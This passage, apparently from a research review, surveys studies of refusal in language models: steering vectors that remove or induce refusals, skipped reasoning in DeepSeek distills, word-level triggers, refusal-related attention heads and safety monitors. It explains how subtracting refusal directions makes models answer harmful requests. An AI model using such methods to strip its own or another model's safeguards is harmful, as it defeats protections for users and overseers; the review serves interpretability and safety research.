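Between the two extremes, the average for harmful requests rose gradually with λ and was around 0.5 near λ = 0. The sample outputs show that at least some individual responses were intermediate, not just the average. Llama 2 normally refused to write a social media post in favour of euthanasia. At λ = −0.6 it offered arguments for the post while warning that the subject was controversial, and at −1 it wrote the post. Pushed towards refusal at 0.8, it declined to write a haiku but then wrote one. When asked how to drive out a roommate, however,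 it still refused at −0.6 and complied only at −1. The method gives the euthanasia and roommate requests the same reading, so something else about them must have made the difference, as Marshall and colleagues also found.

Cyberey and Evans built this direction from harmful and everyday prompts, so these results are about varying refusal in general. Their work on political topics used other models and a different signal.

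### Skipped reasoning in DeepSeek models

DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese reasoning model that its developer also distilled into smaller models by training them on its outputs. Cyberey and Evans tested three of these, all based on Qwen2.5, on 513 harmful, 500 everyday and 1,455 politically sensitive prompts. The models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but on most of the political prompts they left the reasoning section empty. Cyberey and Evans call this thought suppression.

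| Model | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 7B | Everyday | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 7B | Political | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| 32B | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 32B | Everyday | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 32B | Political | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

In the 7B model, 97 percent of political refusals came without any reasoning, compared with 19 percent of refusals of harmful requests. This is good behavioural evidence that the two kinds of refusal arise differently. On about 44 percent of the political prompts, the model skipped its reasoning but did not use a refusal phrase, and many of those answers repeated the government's position. If a single signal, much stronger for political prompts, had cut off the reasoning, the model should have refused far more of those prompts.

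The form of caution varied with the subject. When models skipped their reasoning, they refused most often on subjects such as Falun Gong and the Cultural Revolution, and answered without refusing most often on Taiwan and Tibet. They also treated a few harmful requests like political ones. When asked how to change someone's beliefs by brainwashing, the 7B model skipped its reasoning and answered with a statement about China's core socialist values.

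Skipped reasoning is easier to measure than refusal because it depends on a single token. Cyberey and Evans subtracted the probability that the model starts to reason from the probability that it leaves the reasoning section empty, and used the result to weight prompts as before. In the 7B model, political prompts had the highest average readings along the resulting direction, followed by harmful and then everyday prompts. This order matches how often each group makes the model skip reasoning, so it doesn't show that the readings track how sensitive individual prompts are.

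Steering against this direction brought the reasoning back. The 7B model had refused to say what happened in China on June 4, 1989, but under steering it described the protests and the violent response. Asked for arguments in favour of Taiwan's independence, it mixed arguments from both sides at a coefficient of −0.5 and argued for independence at −1.5. The steered answers weren't always accurate. At −1.5, the model stated in its reasoning that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971, the year it actually lost its seat at the United Nations.

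One example on the project page for *Steering the CensorShip* suggests that skipped reasoning and refusal can change separately. The request was for code words based on Winnie the Pooh that could be used to criticise Xi Jinping without alerting online censors. With steering at −1.5, the model generated reasoning that the request might be harmful, then refused. It began to help only at −2.5. This is a single prompt, and Cyberey and Evans don't report how the same steering changes the refusal rate for harmful requests, which is needed to test whether the steering is selective.

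### Political and harmful requests in Qwen3-Next

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, measured both kinds of refusal while steering. They used a judge model instead of phrase lists because Chinese models often avoid a question by changing the subject or giving the government's account. The judge marks each of five answers to a prompt as a refusal (+1) or not (−1). The refusal confidence is the average of these marks, with more weight on answers the model gives a higher probability. With equal weights, three refusals and two real answers would give 0.2.

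Intermediate confidence scores may not reflect uncertainty in the model being tested. According to the paper, the five answers come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. That should produce the same answer five times, so any disagreement would come from the judge.

García-Ferrero and colleagues also changed how they calculated the direction. Refused and answered prompts differ in many ways besides refusal, and an ordinary difference in means, Δ, includes all of them. Their ridge-regularised version is

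v = (C + εI)⁻¹ Δ

where C describes how activations vary among the answered prompts and εI is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. As a toy example, let Δ = (2, 1), and let the answered prompts have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. With ε close to zero, the formula gives (0.5, 4), which points almost entirely along the second axis. A difference of 2 on the first axis is only one standard deviation, while a difference of 1 on the second is two. A weighted ridge version also gives more weight to prompts with higher refusal confidence, as Cyberey and Evans had done.

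García-Ferrero and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. They tested it on 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They calculated vectors from two training sets. The smaller set contrasted sensitive Chinese political prompts with ordinary questions about China, and the larger one added mathematics, code, everyday conversation and more political prompts.

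| Training set | Method | Political prompts refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | None | 92.4% | 99% |
| China only | Difference in means | 33.2% | 81% |
| China only | Ridge | 27.1% | 82% |
| China only | Weighted difference | 55.0% | 91% |
| China only | Weighted ridge | 47.4% | 90% |
| Larger set | Difference in means | 58.8% | 92% |
| Larger set | Ridge | 67.1% | 87% |
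| Larger set | Weighted difference | 33.7% | 84% |
| Larger set | Weighted ridge | 23.8% | 99% |

The weighted ridge vector from the larger set cut political refusals from 92.35 to 23.82 percent and left refusals of harmful requests at 99 percent. García-Ferrero and colleagues regard the drop in political refusals as full removal, because some of the political prompts could count as harmful, for example by inciting insurrection. Most general benchmark scores changed little, but accuracy on a set of engineering questions fell from 76.9 to 67.7 percent.

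The results for all eight vectors are better evidence of separate signals than the one success alone. If both kinds of refusal depended on a single signal, a vector that stopped more political refusals than another would have to lower that signal further, and so would stop at least as many refusals of harmful requests. But the weighted ridge vector stopped the most political refusals and no refusals of harmful requests. The plain ridge vector from the same data left 67 percent of political prompts refused, yet it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 12 percentage points. This difference is hard to explain by saying that political and harmful prompts lie at different distances from one refusal threshold.

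These results still warrant caution. The vectors differed in dose and changed between 4 and 16 layers, so some may have done more incidental damage than others. JailbreakBench requests are also blatantly harmful, so a vector could make the model considerably less cautious without changing its response to them. Borderline harmful requests would be a stricter test. It is also unclear whether the larger training set included any harmful requests. The researchers report adding some, but their stated total of 5,209 prompts equals the number of political and ordinary prompts alone.

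The same method was much less selective in two models with 4 billion parameters. In one, political refusals fell from 89 to 33 percent and refusals of harmful requests from 99 to 55 percent. In the other, a reasoning model, political refusals fell from 81 to 35 percent and refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 78 percent. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals in a similar way, while the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately.

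That may be right, but each small model got only one kind of vector. Seven of the eight vectors lowered the 80B model's score on harmful requests by 7 to 18 points, so without the eighth, it too would have seemed to have a shared signal. The automatic search for doses and layers also ignored harmful requests, selecting only for settings that removed political refusals and changed ordinary answers as little as possible. A failure to steer selectively may therefore come from a poorly chosen vector rather than from how the model represents caution.

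### Inducing refusals, and the number of dimensions

García-Ferrero and colleagues also reversed the best vector to make the 80B model refuse more. They tested it on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. The refusal rate on these questions rose from 25 to nearly 50 percent with very little effect on general prompts, and to 72 percent with a modest effect. Steering strong enough to make the model refuse every political question also made it refuse most general prompts.

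A single signal could produce this kind of selectivity. If political questions start closer to the threshold than general ones, a small push can move only the political questions across, while a larger push moves everything across. The vector came from prompts about China but also worked on other countries' politics, so it isn't specific to Chinese subjects. At high strengths, it evidently affects non-political questions too.

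García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal is spread over many dimensions and not concentrated in a single direction, because the ten largest entries of the vector at layer 42 make up only 1.9 percent of its total magnitude. This shows that no small group of coordinates carries the signal, but it doesn't show how many independent refusal signals there are. A single direction can use every coordinate, as the vector (0.6, 0.8) does. The model's residual stream has 2,048 numbers per token, and in a random direction of that size the ten largest entries would also make up about 1.9 percent of the sum of the absolute values.

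Steering with several directions at once is a better way to count the directions involved in refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one dimension is enough to steer safety refusals, and that several distinct directions give similar control. Even five dimensions did not capture refusal in broader contexts, such as refusing a harmless question because of an instruction to refuse everything.

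### Doses and topics in Qwen3-8B

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank added or subtracted the political direction in Qwen3-8B at doses from 0 to 50, in steps of 5. Refusals of Tiananmen prompts fell from 100 percent to zero by a subtracted dose of 35, and never rose from one dose to the next. Labels from three judge models suggest that evasive answers replaced refusals before factual ones did.

Each point on the smooth-looking curve averages only eight prompts. The average would fall just as steadily if each prompt switched abruptly from refusal to an answer at a different dose. The evasive answers are better evidence of an intermediate state, although Frank treats the labels for these answers as exploratory.

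Without steering, the model refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, all eight about Tiananmen and one about Falun Gong. That number depends on what counts as a refusal. In a separate run with 120 prompts, an automated check also found 9 refusals, but of two people who read the answers, one counted 22 and the other 44.

To find out how easily other topics lead to refusal, Frank added the direction to the matched control prompts. One control, "Is Vladimir Putin a dictator?", is paired with the same question about Xi Jinping. At a dose of 50, the model refused six of the eight controls for internal Party politics, six for Xinjiang, five for Xi and Party rule, and half of those for the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. It never refused the controls for Hong Kong and Falun Gong, and the judges often labelled its answers slanted instead.

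Frank describes these results as different thresholds for different topics. A single shared threshold could also explain them, if the controls start at different distances from it. Telling the two explanations apart would require each category's readings before steering. Either way, someone steering the model can't get the same effect on every topic with a single dose.

The readings without steering are a more direct reason to doubt a single threshold. In an exploratory set of 17 prompts, readings for the same political keyword ranged from 6.2 in a question about tourism to 8.2 in an openly political one. The model refused a prompt with a reading of 7.76 but gave a factual answer to one with 8.19, so a single refusal threshold on this reading can't explain both results. Either other features of the prompt also affect refusal, or the direction is slightly inaccurate and a better one would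 give the refused prompt the higher reading.

### The gate head and the amplifying heads

Frank also looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn a recognised topic into a refusal. An attention module has many heads, each moving information between tokens in its own way. One head at layer 17 concentrates on the sensitive word, and Frank calls it the gate. It comes just after layers 15 and 16, where the political reading forms. The later amplifying heads, at layers 22 and 23, attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so Frank concludes that they respond to the gate's output and don't process the topic again.

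The evidence for the gate comes from swapping activations between paired prompts. Putting the control's activation into the sensitive prompt had an effect of 1.1 percent, and the reverse swap had an effect of 0.3 percent. Both effects are small, but randomly reversing the direction of the swaps almost never produced a result as large (p ≈ 0.0001). Frank tested ten of the model's 1,152 heads this way, so one of the others could be a better candidate.

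The evidence for the amplifying heads is that they depend on the gate. When Frank disabled the gate, five later heads lost 5 to 26 percent of their push towards refusal. The sixth head normally pushes against refusal. In a smaller check, disabling the gate caused an average reduction of 10.5 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths. The gate and the amplifying heads together directly contribute less than 1 percent of the refusal signal. Most of it comes from other heads and from MLPs, so "amplifying" may overstate what these heads do.

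Disabling a gate doesn't necessarily stop refusals. Frank found a similar arrangement in Phi-4-mini and had people score its replies to 33 harmful requests. The model refused all 33 normally and 32 after an intervention on its gate, but only 8 after an intervention on ten heads in several layers. Control of refusal is therefore distributed, at least in that model.

In the same replies, a sensitivity reading poorly predicts the outcome for a single prompt. Changes in the reading correlated with refusal at 0.43 across all the interventions, but at −0.09 within each intervention (95 percent interval −0.38 to 0.22). The reading helps to tell strong interventions from weak ones, but there is no sign that it identifies which prompts a given intervention will affect. The within-intervention estimate is imprecise because most of the interventions changed almost every reply or almost none.

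None of these tests measured the head's output for prompts of increasing sensitivity, so the "gate" could act like a switch or its output could rise gradually. The tests in Qwen3-8B used political prompts, while the human-scored replies in Phi-4-mini were to harmful requests. Running both kinds of prompt through one model would show whether political and safety refusals share a gate.

### Steering before or after the signals meet

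These results would fit together if political and harmful content had separate signals that both contribute to a common refusal signal. Suppose the refusal signal is r = h + p, where h is harm and p is political sensitivity. A political prompt has h = 0 and p = 3.5, and a harmful one has h = 5 and p = 0. Setting p to zero stops the political refusal but leaves r at 5 for the harmful prompt, so the model still refuses it. Subtracting enough from r stops both refusals. An experimenter could therefore find either one signal or two in the same model, depending on where they intervene.

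A common later signal would explain why all the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues tested could raise refusals in general, and why most of the political vectors in Qwen3-Next weakened safety. Refused political prompts have high values of both p and r, so a contrast between refused and answered prompts mixes the two. Qwen3-Next provides the best evidence that p exists separately from r, since one of its political vectors did not weaken safety. The evidence in smaller models is weaker and comes mostly from cosines and from the skipped reasoning in the DeepSeek models.

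If the side effects come from r, removing a steering vector's component along r should reduce them. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) did this with vectors for other behaviours, which had changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction made those changes consistently smaller in Qwen models of several sizes. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) searches for a subspace whose removal best preserves refusals of harmful requests, while limiting how much the intended effect weakens and how many harmless requests the model starts to refuse.

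The same subtraction would make a sharper test of political caution, because a political vector without its refusal component can't lower r directly at the layer where it acts. If the vector still prevented political refusals, it would have to work through another signal that later layers turn into refusal, such as p. If it no longer prevented them, the original vector had probably been suppressing refusal itself.

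## How single words move the refusal signal

Two prompts on different topics usually also differ in purpose, length and phrasing, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference between their readings. Adding one word to an otherwise unchanged prompt avoids most of this problem. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used this method on eight open chat models from the Qwen3.5, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

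Qwen3.5-4B refused harmful prompts more often when each contained one added harm word unrelated to the request. It refused the 321 original prompts 39 percent of the time on average. Refusals rose by 32 percentage points when the word came at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. On 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time, a harm word at the end raised refusals by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model.

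However, the models may have treated the added word as part of the request. When Zhang and colleagues appended extreme words to ordinary harmless prompts, 98.6 percent of Qwen3.5-4B's refusals discussed the word as part of what the user wanted. An added word can therefore change the apparent request, so the experiment can't fully separate sensitivity to words from sensitivity to requests.

### Separating the words from the prompts

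To find out what harm words have in common, Zhang and colleagues used 24 word pairs, each with a harm word and a neutral word of matching length, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". They appended each word separately to each of 96 prompts, recorded the activations at the last two tokens before the reply, and subtracted the neutral version's activations from the harm version's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, including the effect of adding a word.

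Each of the resulting 2,304 differences is the sum of four parts:

D = shared + prompt + word + interaction

The shared part is the average of all the differences. The prompt part is the average for one prompt minus the shared part, the word part is the average for one word minus the shared part, and the interaction is the remainder. For an invented example that uses single numbers instead of vectors, suppose "bomb" shifts two prompts by 4 and 1, and "illegal" shifts them by 6 and 5. The shared part is 4. The first prompt's average is 5, so its prompt part is +1, and the average for "bomb" is 2.5, so its word part is −1.5. These three parts add up to 3.5, but "bomb" shifts the first prompt by 4, so the interaction is 0.5.

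The table gives each part's share of the squared length of the differences in a late layer of Qwen3.5-4B.

| Part | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 30% | 21% |
| Prompt | 32% | 33% |
| Word | 15% | 16% |
| Interaction | 23% | 30% |

The shared part is twice the size of the word part at the second-to-last token, which is the ratio Zhang and colleagues emphasise, but only about 1.3 times the size at the last token. The last token also matters more for behaviour, since steering there alone changed refusals by 7.0 points, compared with 1.1 points at the token before it. The shared signal is therefore less dominant than it would appear from the two-to-one ratio alone.

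The direction of the shifts is the better evidence for a common signal. Averaged over the prompts, 21 of the 24 words moved the activations in nearly the same direction as the shared part, with cosines of 0.82 to 0.96. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusals. A single direction accounts for 76 to 89 percent of the squared length of the 24 average shifts, so harm words seem to differ mostly in how far they move the activations along that direction.

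This direction also works for new material. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated it without the prompts and words they were testing, the harm word still gave a higher reading than its neutral partner in 95 percent of cases. The size of the increase predicted the change in refusals, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after they removed the average effect of each prompt and each word.

### Steering along the shared direction

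Zhang and colleagues then steered all eight models, each along its own direction. A dose of 1 is the average shift that a harm word causes in the model being steered. They subtracted a dose of 1.5 from prompts ending in a harm word and added the same dose to the original prompts. The last column of the table, calculated from the published margins, shows a control with a random direction.

| Model | Refusals removed by subtracting (points) | Refusals added by adding (points) | Refusals removed by random direction (points) |
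|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28 | 39 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 34 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25 | 28 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9 | 10 | 2 |

Random directions of the same length as the real one changed refusals by at most 2 points. The control in the table is stricter. Zhang and colleagues strengthened a random direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. In the two largest models, this control removed about half as many refusals as the real direction. Some of the real direction's effect in those models may therefore come from general disruption, although each model had only one such control direction.

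Halving the dose gave a smaller effect in the same direction in every model. Two doses on each side are too few to detect a sharp bend between them, but Zhang and colleagues also tested ten doses from −3 to +1.5 in Qwen3.5-4B. They used harmless prompts that look harmful, 88.6 percent of which the model normally refuses. The refusal rate rose as the dose increased, from 21.5 percentage points below normal at −3 to 6.2 points above it at +1.5. Like other steering curves, this one doesn't show whether real text produces intermediate readings.

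### A scale for 71,583 words

Real words produce intermediate values, at least on average. Zhang and colleagues appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and averaged the change in the reading for each word. They expressed this average change in standard deviations of the readings across a large set of similar prompts. When they split the 48 prompts in half, the word rankings from the two halves were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95.

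The median word changed the refusal signal by −0.09, the word at the 99th percentile by +0.47 and the highest word by +1.05. The study's 99 harm words averaged +0.49. All of them were above the 84th percentile, but only 52 were in the top 1 percent, so they spread over a range instead of forming a separate group at the top. This looks graded, although an intermediate average can also result from a mixture of full jumps and no change.

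Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes are at the top of the scale, while "bomb" is at the 97th percentile and "shoot" at the 91st, so the scale does not rank words by danger.

To test whether the scale predicts behaviour, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 words from across it and appended them to 64 new prompts, 32 harmful and 32 harmless, that the model refused about half the time. They sorted 24 of the words into eight bins, from the bottom 1 percent of the scale to the top 1 percent. The refusal rate fell by 0.165 in the lowest bin and rose by 0.367 in the highest, and the change in each bin was higher than in the one below it.

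The other seven models, each tested with its own scale, had gaps of 32 to 71 points between the top and bottom bins. In every model, at least five of the seven steps between neighbouring bins went in the expected direction.

Each test prompt had a roughly even chance of being refused, which is where a small shift has the largest visible effect. The size of these changes is therefore weak evidence of how often a single word would matter in ordinary use.

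### What a refusal rate can hide

The average could rise smoothly across the bins even if each prompt flipped abruptly at its own threshold, because each bin averages over three words, 64 prompts and 20 replies to each combination. Frank's dose curve for Tiananmen prompts has the same ambiguity.

Models give nearly all-or-nothing responses to many prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 replies to each of 876 harmful prompts, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 20 labels agreed for 68 percent of the prompts, and fewer than 16 agreed for only 14 percent. Copyright requests were unstable far more often than other kinds, and no self-harm requests were unstable. An average over prompts like these could rise smoothly even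 without a graded signal.

This objection applies less to the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test, because they chose prompts with refusal rates of about one half. The model computes the reading before it samples the first token of the reply, so all 20 replies to a prompt start from the same reading. If about half of them are refusals, a single internal state must leave both outcomes possible. This is hard to reconcile with a model whose every state before the reply is a firm decision to refuse or to comply. However, the property that makes the state intermediate may not lie along this direction.

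Separate curves for each prompt would be more informative than bin averages. With 20 replies per combination, a prompt's refusal rate can be measured in steps of 5 percentage points, which is enough to show whether the rate jumps from 10 to 90 percent or climbs steadily.

### The same word in different contexts

A word's place on the scale depends heavily on the prompts used to measure it. Zhang and colleagues built a second scale for Qwen3.5-4B from 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost never refuses. The two scales had a rank correlation of only 0.32.

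| Word | Percentile on harmless prompts the model tends to refuse | Percentile on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| shoot | 91 | 25 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| hack | 99 | 49 |

The second scale was also worse at predicting refusals of the 64 test prompts, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.92 for the first. Words such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton" ranked high only on the second scale, and they left refusals unchanged. On ordinary prompts, about 95 percent of all words raised the reading. The second scale may therefore partly measure how out of place a word is.

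The difference between the scales may be due to the length of the prompts rather than their sensitivity. The ordinary prompts were 90 to 170 words long, while the others averaged 19 words, and a stray word probably has a different effect at the end of a long text. Measuring both scales on prompts of equal length would separate the two explanations.

Results on XSTest provide more direct evidence that context matters. "Kill" was the top word in both the safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, but the readings still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998. A monitor that added up fixed scores for each word would miss this distinction.

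Models also rank words differently. The other seven models' scales correlated with the first Qwen3.5-4B scale at 0.36 to 0.76, and the Qwen3.5 models agreed most with one another. Each model's top 1 percent contained roughly 700 words, and sixty words were in the top 1 percent for all eight models. The other seven models' scales used only eight prompts each, so noise may account for some of the disagreement.

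Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the same conclusion with a different method in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*. For each of 25 models, they trained a small classifier to imitate the model's refusals, then calculated which words influenced the classifier most. Models from one family often had similar trigger words, and a few triggers, such as words for theft or insults, ranked high across families. This evidence is indirect because the classifiers may rely on different words from the models they imitate.

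An earlier scan of whole vocabularies, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), also found large differences. It tested ten reward models, which score replies during the training of chat models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The rankings varied substantially even between models with similar training, and the framing of the question affected the scores.

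### From the word to the late layers

Qwen3.5-4B identifies the word early, but the word's effect on refusal appears late. At the word's own token, 70 to 88 percent of the difference between a harm word and its neutral partner is specific to that word, and this word-specific part barely predicts refusals. At the end of the prompt, the part shared across harm words is larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 of 32 onwards. MLPs contribute 73 percent of the shift along the shared direction, nearly all of it from layer 18 onwards. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs in late layers produce most of the extra refusal signal for harmful prompts.

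The shift a word causes doesn't simply come from the word's own activations. Zhang and colleagues ran words through the model without any context and measured the component of their activations along the direction. This component's correlation with the shift that the words later caused was between −0.35 and +0.04.

A linear regression on the input embedding, the vector a model assigns to each token before the first layer, nevertheless predicted the shifts on ordinary prompts with a correlation of 0.78. Word length, frequency and token count alone reached 0.46, so some of that accuracy comes from superficial properties. The rest suggests that other directions in the embedding contain information about a word's effect, and that later layers use this information to change the refusal signal.

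An earlier search for taboo in token embeddings found much less. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) divided the 50,265 token embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, into 200 clusters and checked whether each cluster's words had unusual human ratings on five properties. Sixty clusters were unusual in how concrete their words were and 27 in how pleasant, but only six in how taboo. Grindrod and Grindrod discounted two of those six because each contained only one rated word. Three of the remaining four were about medicine, sex and gender, and negative events, topics where taboo words are common.

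This is weak evidence that embeddings lack information about taboo. Only 1,085 tokens had taboo ratings, compared with 12,334 for concreteness, and clustering by overall similarity can miss a property that varies along a single direction. In *subs2vec*, van Paridon and Thompson (2020) predicted human ratings of tabooness using regression on an older kind of word vector. The predictions were much better with vectors trained on film and television subtitles than with vectors trained on Wikipedia, where taboo words seldom appear in their usual contexts.

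Later layers are also a better place to look for tabooness than input embeddings. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) tested how well linear probes could recover 58 word properties, including pleasantness and emotional intensity, from ten models. The probes did better on words in sentences than on words alone, and their accuracy peaked at later layers for emotional properties than for simple ones such as word frequency. The study did not include tabooness. Probing for it in a current chat model, with words in context, would show whether the refusal scale follows human taboos or something specific to safety training.

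### Alarming words and harmful requests

Whether a prompt is harmful can still affect refusal more than its wording does. In a test from *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. It refused 59 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words and 8 percent of those without.

Zhang and colleagues did not test what causes the sensitivity to words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety training links refusal to harmless parts of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each harmful training request. For a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, the harmless version was about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model modified to refuse very little declined 4 percent of these harmless versions.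 After training on harmful requests paired with refusals and everyday requests paired with answers, it declined 71 percent.

The refusal rate fell to 45 percent for the rewordings furthest from the training requests, so the learned tendency to refuse weakens with distance. In Llama 2 after similar training, the activations for refused harmless prompts were also closer to those for the harmless versions than the activations for answered prompts were. If the same process makes models sensitive to single words, a word's effect would depend partly on which requests developers included in safety training. That would help explain why models from one family rank words more alike than models from different families do.

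## Readings on a ladder of doses and a ladder of wording

Changing only a number in a prompt makes the situation it describes more or less dangerous while the rest of the wording stays the same. This is a cleaner test than adding a word such as "bomb", which can change what the user seems to be requesting.

### The dose ladder

In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice. The prompts differ only in the dose. As the dose increases to life-threatening amounts, the model's "afraid" reading rises and its "calm" reading falls, both measured just before the reply.

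To get these readings, the researchers had Claude write short stories whose characters experience each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through the model. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, gives the details. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, 205,200 in all, and none of them named its emotion. The vector for an emotion e is

v_e = (mean activation on stories about e) − (mean activation on all stories)

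The averages leave out roughly the first 50 tokens of each story. The researchers then removed the directions that account for half of the variation in neutral text, which reduces the influence of style and format. A reading is the cosine between v_e and an activation about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

The original work has six numerical ladders, including one in which the user reports how many hours they have gone without food. Claude's readings on these ladders stay between about −0.08 and 0.08. Each reading comes from a single prompt at one dose, so an intermediate value reflects one internal state, not an average over several prompts.

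Hong repeated the experiment in Llama 3.1 8B with Tylenol doses from 500 to 8,000 milligrams. Measuring four emotions (afraid, happy, sad and calm) on six ladders gave 24 trends. Nineteen went in the expected direction, and 20 had a rank correlation stronger than 0.7 in either direction. Only four were weaker, so at least one of the five trends that went the wrong way was strong. But the "afraid" reading rose with both the dose and the hours without food.

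A rank correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence of a graded response, since a response that is only on or off can score higher. A better check would be whether "afraid" rises both below and above the usual adult limit of about 4,000 milligrams a day, or only jumps near it. Hong also plots "cosines" of up to 2.0, although a cosine can't exceed 1. They are probably projections that weren't divided by the length of the activation, an omission that would affect the scale more than the trends.

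Models also represent the size of numbers, as Cacioli found, so a reading might rise just because the number does. A control ladder on which larger numbers are harmless, such as the number of steps someone walked in a day, would help rule this out.

The vectors also depend on the number of stories. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built similar vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts. With eight stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well, but two vectors built independently for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. Vectors built from two halves of a set of 1,000 stories per side had a cosine above 0.99. There was a similar problem with Frank's eight pairs of prompts.

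Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recovered much of the structure of the emotion vectors in Gemma-2-27B before any chat training. But at least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content, which makes the label "afraid" less certain. This tendency can't explain the dose trend, because every reading on the dose ladder comes from the same position in the same sentence.

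The dose ladder measures danger rather than taboo. Someone who has taken too much Tylenol needs urgent medical advice, and a model would be wrong to refuse. The reading is therefore closer to McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes signal than to a refusal signal. Anthropic also describes the vectors as representing the emotional content most relevant to the model's current or upcoming output, so the "afraid" reading might partly reflect the alarmed tone of its reply.

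How such readings affect behaviour is less clear. In Claude, steering with emotions that accompany liked activities made the model prefer the steered activities more (r = 0.85). In Llama, Hong found the reverse (r = −0.96), with much smaller effects. Hong attributes the reversal to a sharp drop in Llama's preference for unsafe activities under positive steering. The graded readings seem more similar across the two models than their effects on behaviour are.

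### One request in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, built the opposite kind of ladder, changing the wording while keeping the danger the same. It starts from 647 harmful requests in three public benchmarks. Each request has an indirect version that implies the aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version. One version is the original, and a language model wrote the other two.

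Two judge models had to agree that the intent was unchanged and that each version was clearly more explicit than the one before. On a sample of 100 requests, two human annotators judged the intent unchanged in 97 and 100 percent of cases. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 percent, but reproduced the full order in only 38 and 33 percent, compared with 17 percent expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the indirect version is the least explicit, but the difference between the direct and blunt versions is doubtful.

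Karne sampled eight replies from Gemma-4-31B to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful when comparing it with the original request, so Gemma evidently did not comply only because the softer versions were harmless.

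Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, also found a steep change, this time across five levels of harm. Models refused 0.3 percent of borderline requests and 57 percent of those at the next level. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent, which Gondil takes as a sign of sharp transitions, but each request came in only three versions, so its rate could normally be only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. Depending on the model, between 18 and 75 of the 300 requests had one of the two middle rates.

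Karne's ladder has internal readings as well as refusals, while the severity ladder for OLMo-3 recorded only refusals. The readings use the method of Zhao and colleagues, which reads harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template. Zero is the average reading on 10,000 ordinary user messages, and one unit is the standard deviation of those readings.

| Wording | Outcome | Requests | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
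|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Refused | 307 | +3.1 | +6.3 |
| Indirect | Answered | 340 | +1.2 | +2.5 |
| Direct | Refused | 576 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| Direct | Answered | 71 | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| Blunt | Refused | 635 | +4.9 | +8.3 |
| Blunt | Answered | 12 | +1.5 | +2.9 |

The harm reading of refused requests rises from +3.1 to +4.9, while that of answered requests stays between +1.2 and +1.5. Latent Guard classifies requests by this reading, using a threshold of +2.1, which falls between the two groups.

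### Does the gap show a category?

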